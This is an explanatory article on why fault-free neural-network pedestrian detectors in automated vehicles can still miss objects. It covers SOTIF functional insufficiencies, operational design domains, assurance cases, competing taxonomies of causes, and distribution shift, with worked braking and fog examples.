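# Why fault-free machine-learning object detectors fail: incomplete operating context, unstated assumptions and interaction effects

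## What does it mean for a detector to fail without a fault?

An object detector locates objects in sensor data and classifies each one, for example as a car, cyclist or pedestrian. In automated vehicles it is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters set by training on examples. Such a detector can miss a pedestrian even when all the hardware works and the software runs exactly as written. Safety engineers call the weakness that causes such a miss a functional insufficiency. It can result from an incomplete description of the operating environment, unrecorded assumptions about pedestrians, or the detector's interactions with the rest of the vehicle and its surroundings.

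### The detector and its place in the vehicle

A car may use a detector to search images from its forward-facing camera for pedestrians. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann et al., 2024) describes the typical system around such a detector, in which sensors deliver data, perception software builds a model of the surroundings, prediction software estimates how other road users will move, and motion planning computes a trajectory for the steering and brakes to carry out. The detector is part of perception, so its output affects the brakes only through prediction and planning, which have weaknesses of their own. In one road test described in the paper, the camera-based perception detected and tracked a pedestrian correctly, but the prediction software did not anticipate that the pedestrian would cross, and the human driver had to take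 over.

According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), training starts with images in which a person has drawn a box around each object and assigned it a class. The network then produces its own boxes for the same images, a loss function reduces the differences to a single number, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to lower that number. Nobody writes down a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so if the annotator overlooks a pedestrian, the training procedure treats that part of the image as background.

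In use, the detector turns each camera image into a list of candidates, each with a box (two numbers for position, two for size), a class and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Candidates with a score of 0.9 are not necessarily correct nine times out of ten, so the score can't automatically be read as a probability. Developers choose a threshold, say 0.5, and the software discards candidates that score below it. To count errors, testers compare the remaining boxes with the labelled ones. Commonly, two boxes match if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. A labelled pedestrian without a matching box is a false negative, and a box without a matching object is a false positive.

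After a false negative, the car may fail to brake and hit the person in front of it. After a false positive, it may brake hard for no reason, and *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) lists the resulting hazard as a collision from behind. A lower threshold reduces the number of missed pedestrians but usually adds false detections, so developers cannot make the detector safe just by setting the threshold as low as possible.

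The risk also depends on how long a miss lasts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that harder braking a moment later can make up for a single missed image, while a persistent miss of an obstacle ahead may leave no room for correction. In an invented example, a car that can brake at 7 m/s² travels at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) towards a pedestrian standing in its lane 40 metres ahead. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, or 13.9²/14, which is about 14 metres. That leaves 26 metres, or roughly 1.9 seconds of travel. At ten images per second, the detector could miss the pedestrian eighteen times in a row and the car could still stop, ignoring delays in the computer and the brakes. If the miss lasts 2.5 seconds, only about 5 metres remain and the car hits the pedestrian at around 39 km/h. Two detectors that each miss one pedestrian image in ten can therefore pose very different risks, depending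 on whether the misses are scattered or consecutive.

### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

ISO 26262, the automotive functional safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018). The malfunction may begin with a random hardware failure or a systematic failure, such as a design or programming mistake. Fu and colleagues give a flipped memory bit and a software deadlock as examples of faults, and list error-correcting codes, watchdog monitors and redundancy among the effective remedies. The ISO 26262 guidelines (ISO, 2018) expressly exclude the systems' "nominal performance", meaning how well they work when nothing is wrong with them.

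That omission is large for a pedestrian detector. Suppose the manufacturer installs a second computer with an identical copy of the network, which can take over if the first computer fails. If the network misses a pedestrian in an image, the copy will miss the same pedestrian, because both do the same calculation on the same input.

ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers the hazards that remain when there is no such fault. ISO (2022) published it to replace a preliminary specification from 2019 and widened its scope to all levels of driving automation. Its central term, functional insufficiency, covers two cases. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour under certain conditions; ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that the specification omits and the system therefore cannot process.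 A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation with the same kind of effect, such as a sensor's limited range. Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply both terms to object detectors. The specification is insufficient if engineers choose a detection range that is too short for the roads on which the car will drive, and the performance is insufficient if the detector finds too few of the obstacles within its range.

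An incomplete specification could itself be considered a design mistake, and so a systematic fault of the kind that ISO 26262 already covers. ISO accepts that this reading is possible, but says engineers still need additional measures because the methods in ISO 26262 are designed to find deviations from intended functionality that is presumed safe. They give little help when the intended functionality is the problem.

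ISO defines "intended functionality" as the specified functionality. In ordinary use, the phrase means what the function is supposed to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down. This wider sense suits a learned detector better. For example, everyone involved intends the car to notice a pedestrian against a low sun, even if no document mentions that condition.

Fu and colleagues analysed more than 2,500 disengagements, occasions on which a test vehicle left automated mode, from the reports that companies filed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles for 2021. Functional insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as system faults did. Fu and colleagues note that the reports are often ambiguous and that companies differ in how much detail they provide, but it is hard to attribute such a large difference to loose wording alone. The count also includes insufficiencies in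 prediction, planning and other functions, and a disengagement is not an accident.

### From insufficiency to harm

ISO 21448 includes a cause-and-effect model that connects a weakness in one component to an injury on the road. In a hypothetical example, the detector misses a pedestrian in low sun. Fu and colleagues list light glare among the conditions that reveal functional insufficiencies.

The chain begins with the functional insufficiency. For example, a network whose training images include very few with the sun in view might assign low scores to figures partly washed out by glare. On most journeys this makes no difference. Until an analysis establishes that the weakness can contribute to hazardous behaviour, ISO calls it only a "potential" functional insufficiency.

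A triggering condition is a specific condition of the scenario that activates the insufficiency. In this example, a pedestrian crosses in front of the sun, which is a few degrees above the road ahead. The failure requires both the pedestrian and the glare, since the detector would have found the pedestrian without the glare. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore count the missed object as part of the triggering condition for a false negative, along with anything else that hindered detection, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

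The activated insufficiency produces an output error, which ISO calls an "output insufficiency". The best candidate box around the pedestrian scores 0.3, below the threshold of 0.5, so the software discards it. The detector's output list contains no pedestrian, and the same happens in the following images.

Hazardous behaviour arises one level up, in the vehicle. Without a detected pedestrian, the prediction software has no pedestrian path to estimate, the planner computes a trajectory through a lane that appears free, and the car keeps its speed. Prediction and planning both meet their specifications for the input they receive. A car that also had a radar would still brake if the radar registered the pedestrian and the software combining the two sensors gave the radar enough weight. ISO therefore distinguishes a single-point functional insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour,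 from a multiple-point one, which does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements.

The last link runs from hazardous behaviour to harm. Failing to brake creates a hazard, the potential for a collision, which becomes a hazardous event when a pedestrian is in the car's path. The people present may still prevent harm if the pedestrian jumps back or a driver brakes in time. For systems that steer and brake under the driver's supervision (level 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 5), ISO also considers driver inattention. A monitoring camera should detect this, but it can have a functional insufficiency of its own, in which case harm may require two insufficiencies and two triggering conditions at once. Gauerhof (2024), in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, describes a fatal accident with Tesla's Autopilot in which the perception function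 misclassified a crossing truck with a white tarpaulin. The driver was not steering, and the car crashed into the truck.

Conditions in the scenario can affect this chain at different points. Glare changes the camera image but not the severity of a collision, while poor road grip lengthens the braking distance without changing the image. The presence of a pedestrian matters for both the image and the severity. Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort conditions this way so that engineers can first work out which vehicle behaviour is dangerous, without modelling the camera, and then reason backwards to the patterns of detector error that would cause it. The result can be a requirement on the detector, such as a limit on how often it may lose an approaching obstacle for longer than a given time.

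### Training data as part of the specification

Hand-written programs and radars can also have functional insufficiencies, but machine learning changes the specification against which engineers would normally check the function.

Engineers can fully state the requirements for a conventional braking controller, such as the brake pressure for a given pedal position, and trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. Nobody has managed to do the same for "there is a pedestrian in this image". The National Academies note that it is unclear how one would specify, in terms of pixels, that an image contains a car. Gauerhof adds that the environment is complex and changes over time. Engineers use machine learning because they cannot write down the rule but can collect examples of correct answers.

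Those examples then serve as part of the specification. According to the National Academies, the data define correct functioning for a machine-learned component, and this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most of these forms are meaningless noise, but the meaningful ones still far outnumber the images in any data set.

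Engineers assume that a detector behaves smoothly between training examples, so that an input lying between two of them should receive an answer between their labels. This assumption often holds, or detectors would not work at all, but it can fail without any visible sign. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for bears. That shortcut was consistent with the training images, and the code had no errors. Learning methods also tend to favour common cases over rare ones, because errors on rare cases add little to the total error that training minimises.

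Engineers may call the low-sun case a performance insufficiency, because the detector finds too few pedestrians in glare, or an insufficiency of specification, because the data that should have defined correct behaviour in glare were missing. Both descriptions fit, which is one reason researchers divide the causes in more than one way. Either way, engineers will not find the problem by reviewing the code or by using a test set with the same gap as the training set.

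### The operational design domain and the assurance case

No manufacturer claims that a pedestrian detector works everywhere. The operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which a driving automation system is designed to function, and ISO adds that "designed" means "specified". These conditions may concern place, time, environment or the vehicle itself, including its speed and the capabilities of its sensors. For example, an ODD might be limited to urban roads in daylight, without snow, at up to 50 km/h. Only a level 5 system, which drives itself, has an unlimited ODD. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) provides a hierarchical taxonomy for specifying ODDs, intended mainly for levels 3 and 4, at which the system does all of the driving within its ODD. The vehicle also has to recognise when it is leaving its ODD, and the National Academies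 warn that if it uses a learned component to check for fog or darkness, that check will make errors too.

An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. For the pedestrian detector, the top claim might be that missed pedestrians pose no unreasonable risk within the ODD. Narrower claims about the training data, the detection rate and the planner's behaviour would support it, and each would need evidence such as test results. The case also needs a criterion for acceptable safety, and ISO suggests, among other options, deriving a tolerable number of accidents per kilometre from traffic statistics. The general form of an assurance case is well established, for example in UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, but its application to learned functions is less so. Gauerhof observes that neither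 ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly states how to ensure the safety of such a function, a gap that the later ISO/PAS 8800 addresses. Gauerhof also cautions against borrowing the evidence from machine-learning research, where a new method counts as progress if it beats others on a benchmark. The best detector on a benchmark may still not be good enough for the road, and one with a lower average score may be safe if it meets the safety requirements.

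## What are the causes, and how do researchers divide them?

Engineers can break the top claim of a pedestrian detector's assurance case into smaller claims by listing the causes that could give a fault-free detector a functional insufficiency, then arguing that the developers have dealt with each one. Three causes cover much of what researchers have listed: an under-specified operating context (an incomplete description of the environment), implicit or unrecorded assumptions, and interaction effects, in which the coupling between parts causes a failure even though each part meets its own requirements.

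Published schemes divide the causes in other ways, and some group weaknesses by how they appear rather than by what causes them. The choice of scheme affects the argument because engineers learn nothing about an unlisted cause from evidence about the listed ones.

### Building the argument on causes

In 2017, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann outlined an assurance case for a network that finds objects in camera images as part of a collision-avoidance system. Its top claim is that the remaining risk from functional insufficiencies in object detection is acceptable. The claim depends on measurable requirements, such as locating people from a given distance, with a given sideways accuracy and given rates of false negatives and false positives. It also assumes that the camera can resolve a person at that distance and that this type of network can perform as required.

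Five sub-goals support the claim, each of them the reverse of a known cause of insufficiency:

- The environment is well defined, and the training data reflect it. Critical situations are often rare or too dangerous to record, so a data set can easily contain too few of them.
- The detector copes with distribution shift, a difference between its training data and the data it meets in use. The appearance of vehicles and pedestrians changes over the years, and drivers may behave differently around automated cars.
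- The detector behaves uniformly across critical situations. The concern here is adversarial examples, images that look ordinary to a person but lead the network to a completely different answer with high confidence.
- The detector works in the car as it did on the training computers. Image filters and buffers may differ between the two, and the network may have come to depend on hidden features of the training set-up.
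- The detector tolerates changes to the system around it. A different lens or camera height can degrade detection in the field even if the tests during development revealed nothing. An update can also improve average performance while losing situations that the old version handled safely.

The proposed evidence falls into five groups, and each sub-goal needs more than one of them. For the training data, developers would show that they have enough images, that these include known critical scenarios, and that they have searched systematically for unknown ones. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result, would let a person check whether the network responded to the pedestrian or to something nearby. Estimates of the network's uncertainty could help identify kinds of input for which it had too few training examples. Tests of the finished detector could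 include computer-generated images, but this adds the assumption that the results carry over to real roads. Checks during driving could compare the detector's output with radar or with the previous image, since a pedestrian rarely vanishes from one image to the next.

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann did not offer this as a complete safety case. They expected much of the evidence to require entirely new verification techniques.

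### From intention to trained network

In *Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function Applied to Automated Driving*, Gauerhof, Munk and Burton (2018) extended the approach to pedestrian detection and regrouped the causes under three gaps. Gauerhof reprints the full paper in an appendix to the dissertation.

Underspecification can occur when the detector's intended functionality is more diverse than the use cases that engineers specified. This idea in the 2018 paper comes from Koopman and Wagner's 2016 work on testing autonomous vehicles.

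The term "semantic gap" comes from Bergenhem and colleagues (2015), who wrote about refining safety requirements for autonomous vehicles. It means relying on implicit knowledge when claiming that a safety goal is satisfied. A goal such as "do not harm pedestrians" is not stated in terms of images, so an engineer has to judge whether a data set adequately represents the people the car will meet. If the engineer leaves the reasons for that judgment unstated, nobody else can check them. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton therefore apply the term in machine learning to claims about the relevance of training, validation and test data.

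The deductive gap arises when engineers use invalid assumptions at different levels of abstraction and so produce a function they did not intend. In a learned detector, it can appear as wrongly learned features. The 2018 paper credits the term to a handbook chapter by Wilhelm, Ebel and Weitzel (2016). Wilhelm and Ebel had already co-written a 2012 paper with Spanfelner and others on the difficulties of applying ISO 26262 to driver assistance.

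In an invented example of the deductive gap, a developer wants the car to detect pedestrians from 40 metres and must convert this into a minimum height in pixels. An object's height in pixels is roughly f × H / Z, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H the object's real height and Z its distance. With f = 1,000, an adult of 1.8 metres is 45 pixels tall at 40 metres, so the developer requires the detector to find everyone who is at least 45 pixels tall. A child of 1 metre reaches that size only at about 22 metres. For the car in the earlier braking example, this cuts the time left for detection from 1.9 seconds to 0.6. The arithmetic is correct and the detector meets its requirement, but the developer assumed an adult's height, which is wrong for children.

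For each gap, Gauerhof, Munk and Burton list validation targets (conditions the developer should demonstrate) and suitable evidence for them. Two targets concern overfitting, where a network matches the details of its training images so closely that it does worse on new ones, and underfitting, where it has not learned enough even from the training images.

| Gap | Validation target | Proposed evidence |
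|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The environment is sufficiently well known | Hazard analysis extended to conditions such as low sun, fog and reflective surfaces; accident data; explicit assumptions and excluded uses |
| Underspecification | The task is sufficiently well known | Requirements for task-specific properties, such as insensitivity to colour or to position in the image |
| Underspecification | Sensitivity to unpredictable or unspecified influences is sufficiently low | Sensitivity studies; review of distribution shift; monitoring of assumptions during driving; field validation; statistical extrapolation |
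| Semantic gap | The description of pedestrian classes is sufficiently accurate | Validation subsets for all variants derivable from the environment; formal requirements where possible; evaluation of specific influences |
| Semantic gap | The description of location accuracy is sufficient | Specifications for training and validation data; evaluation of tolerances and of variation in size and position |
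| Semantic gap | The real and the described environment differ sufficiently little | Comparison of reality with the specification of the validation data; monitoring during driving; fallback modes; pre-processing of images |
| Deductive gap | The data set is sufficient for the intended functionality | Review of how system requirements became machine-learning requirements; distribution of attributes across data sets; independence from unintended relations between objects |
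| Deductive gap | Overfitting is sufficiently low | Pretraining on diverse data; regularisation (limits on how closely the network can fit its data); artificially varied images |
| Deductive gap | Underfitting is sufficiently low | Measures such as a minimum amount of training data for each class variant |
| Deductive gap | Developers sufficiently understand the essential influences on the network | Feature visualisation; adjusted confidence scores; uncertainty estimates; analysis of correlations between errors and features |
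| Deductive gap | The network is sufficiently robust | Tests with distribution shift, adversarial inputs and faulty inputs; statistical evaluation; an integrity test |
| Deductive gap | The learned features are sufficient for the function | Analysis of the features and their correlation with detection results |
| Deductive gap | Parameter changes, platform changes and differences between training and target platforms do not violate safety requirements (three separate targets) | A documented verification specification for any change |

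Nine of the fifteen targets belong to the deductive gap, so it is something of a catch-all for whatever goes wrong after the specification. Much also depends on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. The 2018 paper gives no thresholds and notes that the industry had not yet agreed on how much evidence is enough.

### Context, assumptions and interactions

The 2017 sub-goal on the environment and the 2018 notion of underspecification both largely concern an under-specified operating context. However, the sub-goal covers both describing the environment and collecting images that match the description. A team may describe the environment well but fail to collect matching images, in which case the description needs no correction. Distribution shift also fits under context, although a description that was complete when engineers wrote it can become incomplete later.

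The semantic gap closely matches implicit assumptions, because it is defined in terms of implicit knowledge. The deductive gap only partly overlaps with them. If the developer in the height example had written "pedestrians are at least 1.8 metres tall" in the requirements, the assumption would still be wrong, but it would be explicit and a reviewer could find it by reading. Conversely, an implicit assumption may be true today and do no harm until the car enters a new market. The target on knowing the task also belongs under implicit assumptions, although the 2018 scheme puts it under underspecification, because engineers may expect the detector to ignore the colour of a coat without having stated that as a requirement.

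Interaction effects cover the 2017 sub-goals on the execution platform and the surrounding system, and the 2018 targets on parameters and platforms. Both schemes concentrate on the detector's technical surroundings, and neither has a separate heading for failures that arise between the detector and the planning software or other road users. The 2017 remark about drivers who adapt to automated cars describes such an interaction but appears under distribution shift. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton discuss the rest of the vehicle mainly as a source of protection, for example through radar or a more cautious driving mode when the detector's output is uncertain.

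Overfitting and weak robustness lie partly outside all three causes. Even if engineers described the environment thoroughly, recorded every assumption and left the car unchanged, a network too large for the amount of training data could still memorise its training images. Some overfitting does fall under one of the three causes. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann attribute it to a lack of diversity in the training data, which may in turn result from an incomplete description of the environment. Sensitivity to adversarial examples is harder to classify, because no gap in a specification obviously explains it.

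### One omission in several places

An omission from a specification can recur in every category of gap. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton give the example of firefighters. If the specification does not explicitly include them, the data set may lack them too, and a network trained on it may not recognise them.

Suppose the specification lists adults, children, cyclists pushing their bikes and people in wheelchairs. The data team collects the required number of images for each entry, but none shows a person in a helmet, breathing mask and reflective coat. The network learns to find the people in those images, so it may come to rely on faces, hair or the outline of ordinary clothes. The test team selects its images from the same list and measures a high detection rate. Each team has met its requirements, but the car may still fail to detect a firefighter standing in the road.

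In the 2018 scheme, the incomplete list is a case of underspecification, the claim that the data represent pedestrians falls into the semantic gap, and the unsuitable features belong to the deductive gap. All three describe the same omission, so a safety engineer should not treat them as independent risks. Evidence about the network cannot make up for a poor specification if both rest on the same list. The correction is most useful in the specification, because if the data team only adds photographs of firefighters, the next team to build a data set from the old specification will leave them out again.

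The example also shows that the division into context, assumptions and interactions can be ambiguous. One engineer may say that the description of the environment left out emergency scenes, while another may say that everybody assumed pedestrians wear ordinary clothes, and both would be right. The first diagnosis leads to a longer list of scenes, and the second to a review of what "pedestrian" means, which might also turn up people in carnival costumes. Such an overlap does little harm as long as somebody carries out both reviews.

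A more serious problem is that Gauerhof, Munk and Burton acknowledge that they do not justify why their three gaps are sufficient as sub-goals. They present their case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects a goal to sub-goals and finally to evidence. They connect the main goal, "the function meets its intended functionality", to the three gaps by arguing that developers have sufficiently reduced the root causes of functional insufficiencies. They also do not evaluate the validation targets. A developer could therefore meet all fifteen targets without having established the main goal.

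The division into gaps may be justified because the gaps follow the stages of development. Developers turn an intention into a specification, describe the specification in data, and train a network on the data, so any difference between the intention and the network must have entered at one of these stages. This argument is plausible for the detector alone but weaker for the vehicle, because a detector that does exactly what its developers intended may still deliver its output too late for the planner. The division into context, assumptions and interactions is not exhaustive either, because it leaves out overfitting.

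### Causes and symptoms

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, separates causes, insufficiencies, errors and failures, which lists of weaknesses often mix. The chain from insufficiency to failure resembles ISO's cause-and-effect model, but Burton adds an explicit earlier step in which a cause, such as unsuitable training data, produces the insufficiency, such as poor generalisation to new inputs. Burton adapts the chain from a general model of dependable computing in which faults lead to errors and errors to failures.

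The model starts from an assume-guarantee contract, a component specification that promises stated behaviour only while listed assumptions hold. Burton writes the condition as

∀i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

For every input i in the input space I, if the assumptions A hold, the output M(i) of the machine-learning system must satisfy the guarantees G. Nobody can prove this for all possible images, so engineers estimate a failure rate by dividing the number of tested inputs that satisfy A but violate G by the number that satisfy A. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 inputs, if 8,000 satisfy A and 16 of those violate G, the failure rate is 0.2 per cent. The calculation leaves out the other 2,000 inputs, even if the detector missed pedestrians in them. Burton says a complete safety argument must also show that the requirements have no significant specification insufficiencies, but does not develop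 this part. The causal model is therefore most detailed about what happens after engineers choose A and G, but the firefighter was left out before then.

Burton sorts the evidence by its role in the chain. Developers measure the failure rate directly, test for particular insufficiencies, check how many remaining errors the car catches during operation, and change the design if the argument is still too weak. They then repeat the cycle. In an example analysis for pedestrian detection, the response to poor generalisation depends on its cause. The analysis proposes a balanced training set as the design measure for underspecification. It lists no design measure for distribution shift and relies instead on detecting unfamiliar inputs while the car is driving.

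Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, divide the insufficiencies of neural networks into five types: lack of generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. They group weaknesses by where they become visible rather than by cause. Poor generalisation and robustness appear when the input changes, poor explainability when someone examines the network's inner workings, implausibility in the output (a pedestrian of impossible size, for instance), and inefficiency in the demand for computing time and memory. Sämann and colleagues separately divide the causes into those inherent in current AI technology and those that developers introduce through specification, data, network design and training. They leave the concrete links between the five insufficiencies and the remedies to future work.

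The entry for generalisation includes unfamiliar clothing, cities on another continent and a camera in a new mounting position, but in the 2017 scheme the moved camera falls under changes to the surrounding system. The distinction matters because collecting recordings from more cities will not necessarily fix a drop in accuracy that began when the camera was moved 20 centimetres lower.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point in general terms: the same output error can have different sources and so need different remedies. It lists fourteen "safety concerns", defined as sources of functional insufficiencies, in four categories: the open world, data, network characteristics, and analysis and evaluation. The open-world category includes the limits on how fully anyone can specify an operating environment. Distribution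 shift appears twice in the list, once for changes in the outside world that developers cannot stop, such as the arrival of electric scooters, and once for differences they can influence, such as whether the training images come from the same type of camera as the one in the car.

The categories are meant to help the relevant teams in a company take responsibility for each concern, and they do not correspond neatly to causes of missed pedestrians. For example, a poor performance metric, which belongs to the evaluation category, does not make a finished detector miss anyone, but it can allow a detector that misses people to pass its tests. Abrecht and colleagues accept overlaps between concerns, since one remedy may address several. They also assume for simplicity that the system will not change in major ways, such as by gaining a new type of sensor or combining sensors differently. This assumption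 leaves out many of the interaction effects that the 2017 scheme was designed to include.

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) observe that there is no common taxonomy of these limitations, and that ISO/PAS 8800 and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 list different properties. They adopt the five types of Sämann and colleagues and assess each one both as a safety hazard and as an opportunity for an attacker. In the security assessment, they rate the risks from poor generalisation and poor robustness as high, those from poor explainability and implausibility as medium, and those from inefficiency as medium or low. The ratings are expert judgements about an assumed vehicle, not measured attack or accident rates. A list of symptoms works well for a security assessment, because an attacker with an adversarial sticker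 can exploit a weakness whatever its cause.

Symptoms are also easier to observe. A tester can measure how much the detection rate drops in rain without knowing why. But Sämann and colleagues point out that insufficiencies become apparent only on particular data, so the tester needs the right images first. A search for causes can begin earlier. A reviewer can ask whether the specification covers firefighters before anyone has recorded an image. The reviewer can also compare the camera height in a new car model with the height used for the training data before the car leaves the factory.

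The drawback is that engineers have to infer causes, and they may infer the wrong one. Burton calls for combining engineering judgement with statistical studies of how properties of inputs and networks relate to failures. For example, if a detector starts to miss pedestrians after it is moved to a new car model, engineers can record the same scenes with the camera at the old and new heights. If the misses disappear at the old height, the mounting position is probably responsible. Otherwise, they still have to check the lens, the image processing and the pedestrians themselves.

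## How does an incomplete description of the operating environment lead to missed objects?

The earlier example of an ODD, urban roads in daylight without snow, does not mention fog. Because fog is not excluded, the car will drive on a foggy morning, even if its developers never considered how fog affects a camera image.

### From the description to the missed pedestrian

Abrecht and colleagues describe the operational design domain (ODD) as the means of working out a strategy for acquiring data. If a condition such as fog is missing from the ODD, the data team plans no recording trips for it and sets no target number of images. A few foggy images may still enter the data set by chance, but without a "fog" label nobody can count them.

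If no training image shows fog, the network's response to fog does not affect the training error, so training does not correct that response. The network still computes an answer for every foggy image. Fog lowers the contrast between a pedestrian's grey coat and the road behind it, so the best box around the pedestrian might score 0.7 in one image and 0.2 in the next. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would report the pedestrian intermittently or not at all.

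The confidence score is also an unreliable sign that an input is new to the network. Abrecht and colleagues point out that the usual confidence scores assume a closed world with a fixed set of classes, and that they match actual error rates less closely on data unlike the training data.

Test images chosen from the same description have the same gap, as in the firefighter example. Suppose the detector misses 2 per cent of pedestrians in clear air and 40 per cent in fog, and one pedestrian in a hundred appears in fog. A test set without fog gives a miss rate of 2 per cent. Even a test set that matches real traffic gives only 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 40, or about 2.4 per cent. Few reviewers would be alarmed by the difference, although fog accounts for about a sixth of all misses in the second set. Misses in fog also tend to be consecutive, because fog persists from one image to the next.

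Separating training and test images more strictly prevents leakage, in which almost identical images from one recording end up in both sets and make the results look too good. However, it does not add conditions that are missing from the recordings. Cityscapes, a data set of street scenes, assigns each city to only one of its sets for training or evaluation. A team that splits its data this way but records every city only on clear days will still have no fog in its test set.

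An omission does not always lead to a hazard. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, if a network misclassifies an unfamiliar road sign as another sign, and both require the car to stop, the car still behaves correctly. But the more unfamiliar images the car encounters, the more likely it is to make a dangerous error.

### Rare situations

The omission of fog is easy to correct once someone notices it. Rare situations are harder to account for because there are so many kinds and each contributes so little data.

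Safety engineers usually calculate risk as exposure (how often a situation occurs) multiplied by severity (how bad the outcome would be). Standard training gives every example the same weight, so it accounts for exposure but not severity. A situation that is a hundred times rarer than another but has consequences a hundred times worse carries the same risk, yet it has only a hundredth of the influence on training. Abrecht and colleagues describe how developers can correct for this by giving severe cases more weight in the loss function or by showing them to the network more often. But extra data for rare cases may change performance on other cases, and neither correction works for a situation nobody has thought of.

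Abrecht and colleagues warn in particular about heavy tails, where the probability of unusual events falls so slowly that developers cannot neglect them. For example, if there were 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, each occurring on average once in 10 million kilometres, a car would encounter one of them about every 1,000 kilometres. A test fleet that drove 1 million kilometres would probably encounter about 950 of the 10,000 kinds, most of them only once. Even if the developers added all of these to the specification and the training data, customers' cars would still encounter an unrecorded kind about every 1,100 kilometres, which is only slightly less often than before the test drives.

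### Why a more detailed description is not enough

How much detail an operational design domain (ODD) needs depends on its use. For planning, a description of an intersection can be limited to lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users. For a camera-based detector, the description must also cover lighting, weather, and the colours and textures of everything in view. Abrecht and colleagues argue that an ODD cannot be refined down to the pixel, because the number of combinations becomes practically infinite. They also consider it practically impossible to list all the relevant properties of the world. An ODD can therefore only be a coarse description in human terms.

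They advise deliberately leaving some of the detail to chance. The team uses the ODD to decide where and when to record, and recordings from varied real situations then include details that nobody specified and that a test track or computer-generated scene may lack. This is sensible, but a team that never records in fog will not collect the unspecified details that come with it.

Ryan and McDermid make a more radical objection. In the position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, they argue that people describe the operating domain in terms of roads and weather, while a network works on arrays of numbers and so has a different operating domain. If a conventional component has a permitted temperature range, a simple sensor can check whether the component is within it. A learned detector has no comparable boundary, and conditions that are difficult for people, such as fog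 or rain, will not necessarily be difficult for the network in the same way. In one of their examples, the object detector YOLOv5 classified a piece of street art on a building as a bus, a case that an ODD is unlikely to list. Abrecht and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a detector classified a monkey as a person after somebody had pasted a guitar over the monkey.

Ryan and McDermid's argument shows that a detector can fail in conditions well within an operational design domain (ODD) that its writers consider complete. They conclude that a tighter ODD will at best "plug a few more holes" and may create false confidence. They would rather examine the trained network to find out where it works, then design safeguards for the gaps, but they have not demonstrated this approach and say they are unsure how feasible it is. An operator would still need the written ODD to decide whether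 to send the car out on a given day, since a list of network features would be little help with that.

### Distribution shift over time and place

A detector can face distribution shift even when its operational design domain (ODD) is described thoroughly. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the distribution of conditions in the ODD, which people describe in words, from the distribution of sensor data, such as pixels. The sensor data can change while the ODD description remains accurate. For example, a five-year-old camera still records "urban roads in daylight", but its images may no longer resemble those from a new camera.

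The operating environment changes over time with the seasons, fashion and technology. Electric scooters, for example, are missing from many detection data sets, and according to Abrecht and colleagues a detector trained on such data would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. The rider is still detected, but the prediction software may predict movement at walking speed.

A detector trained in one region may likewise meet objects and weather in another that its training data hardly contained. Differences can also arise during development, for example when a team combines images from several cameras, processes them differently or adds computer-generated scenes. If the training data don't match conditions on the road, the network may lack suitable features for those conditions. Developers will also misjudge how well the network will perform if the test data don't match, and they may not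 find out until customers are driving. However, images from several cameras and mounting positions can make training more robust and testing more demanding.

Even a small change in the operating environment can make a learned system perform poorly. The National Academies describe a learned controller for racing drones that beat a human champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human pilots easily outperformed it. The controller was not an object detector, but it too depended more on its training conditions than its results suggested.

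### Two meanings of "underspecification"

The missing entry for fog is an example of what Gauerhof, Munk and Burton call underspecification, where the specification is narrower than the intention. Machine-learning researchers use the same word for a different problem, which can remain even when the specification is complete.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define it in terms of the training pipeline. Let P be the distribution from which the training data come. A model f has the risk

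R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

which is the average loss ℓ when the model receives an input X with the correct label Y, both drawn from P. Developers check this risk on a test set drawn at random from the same distribution. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models with a similarly low risk. The equation x + y = 10 has the same property: it is satisfied by 2 and 8 and also by 5 and 5, and nothing in it favours either pair.

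This becomes a safety problem when models that score equally well on the usual test behave differently on other data. Suppose that most pedestrians cast a visible shadow in clear daylight. One trained network may rely mainly on the outline of the body, and another on the dark patch where the feet meet the shadow. Both find 98 per cent of pedestrians in the usual test, which is done in clear air, so developers cannot tell from the result which network they have. In fog, where there are hardly any shadows, the first network might still find 90 per cent of pedestrians and the second only 60 per cent.

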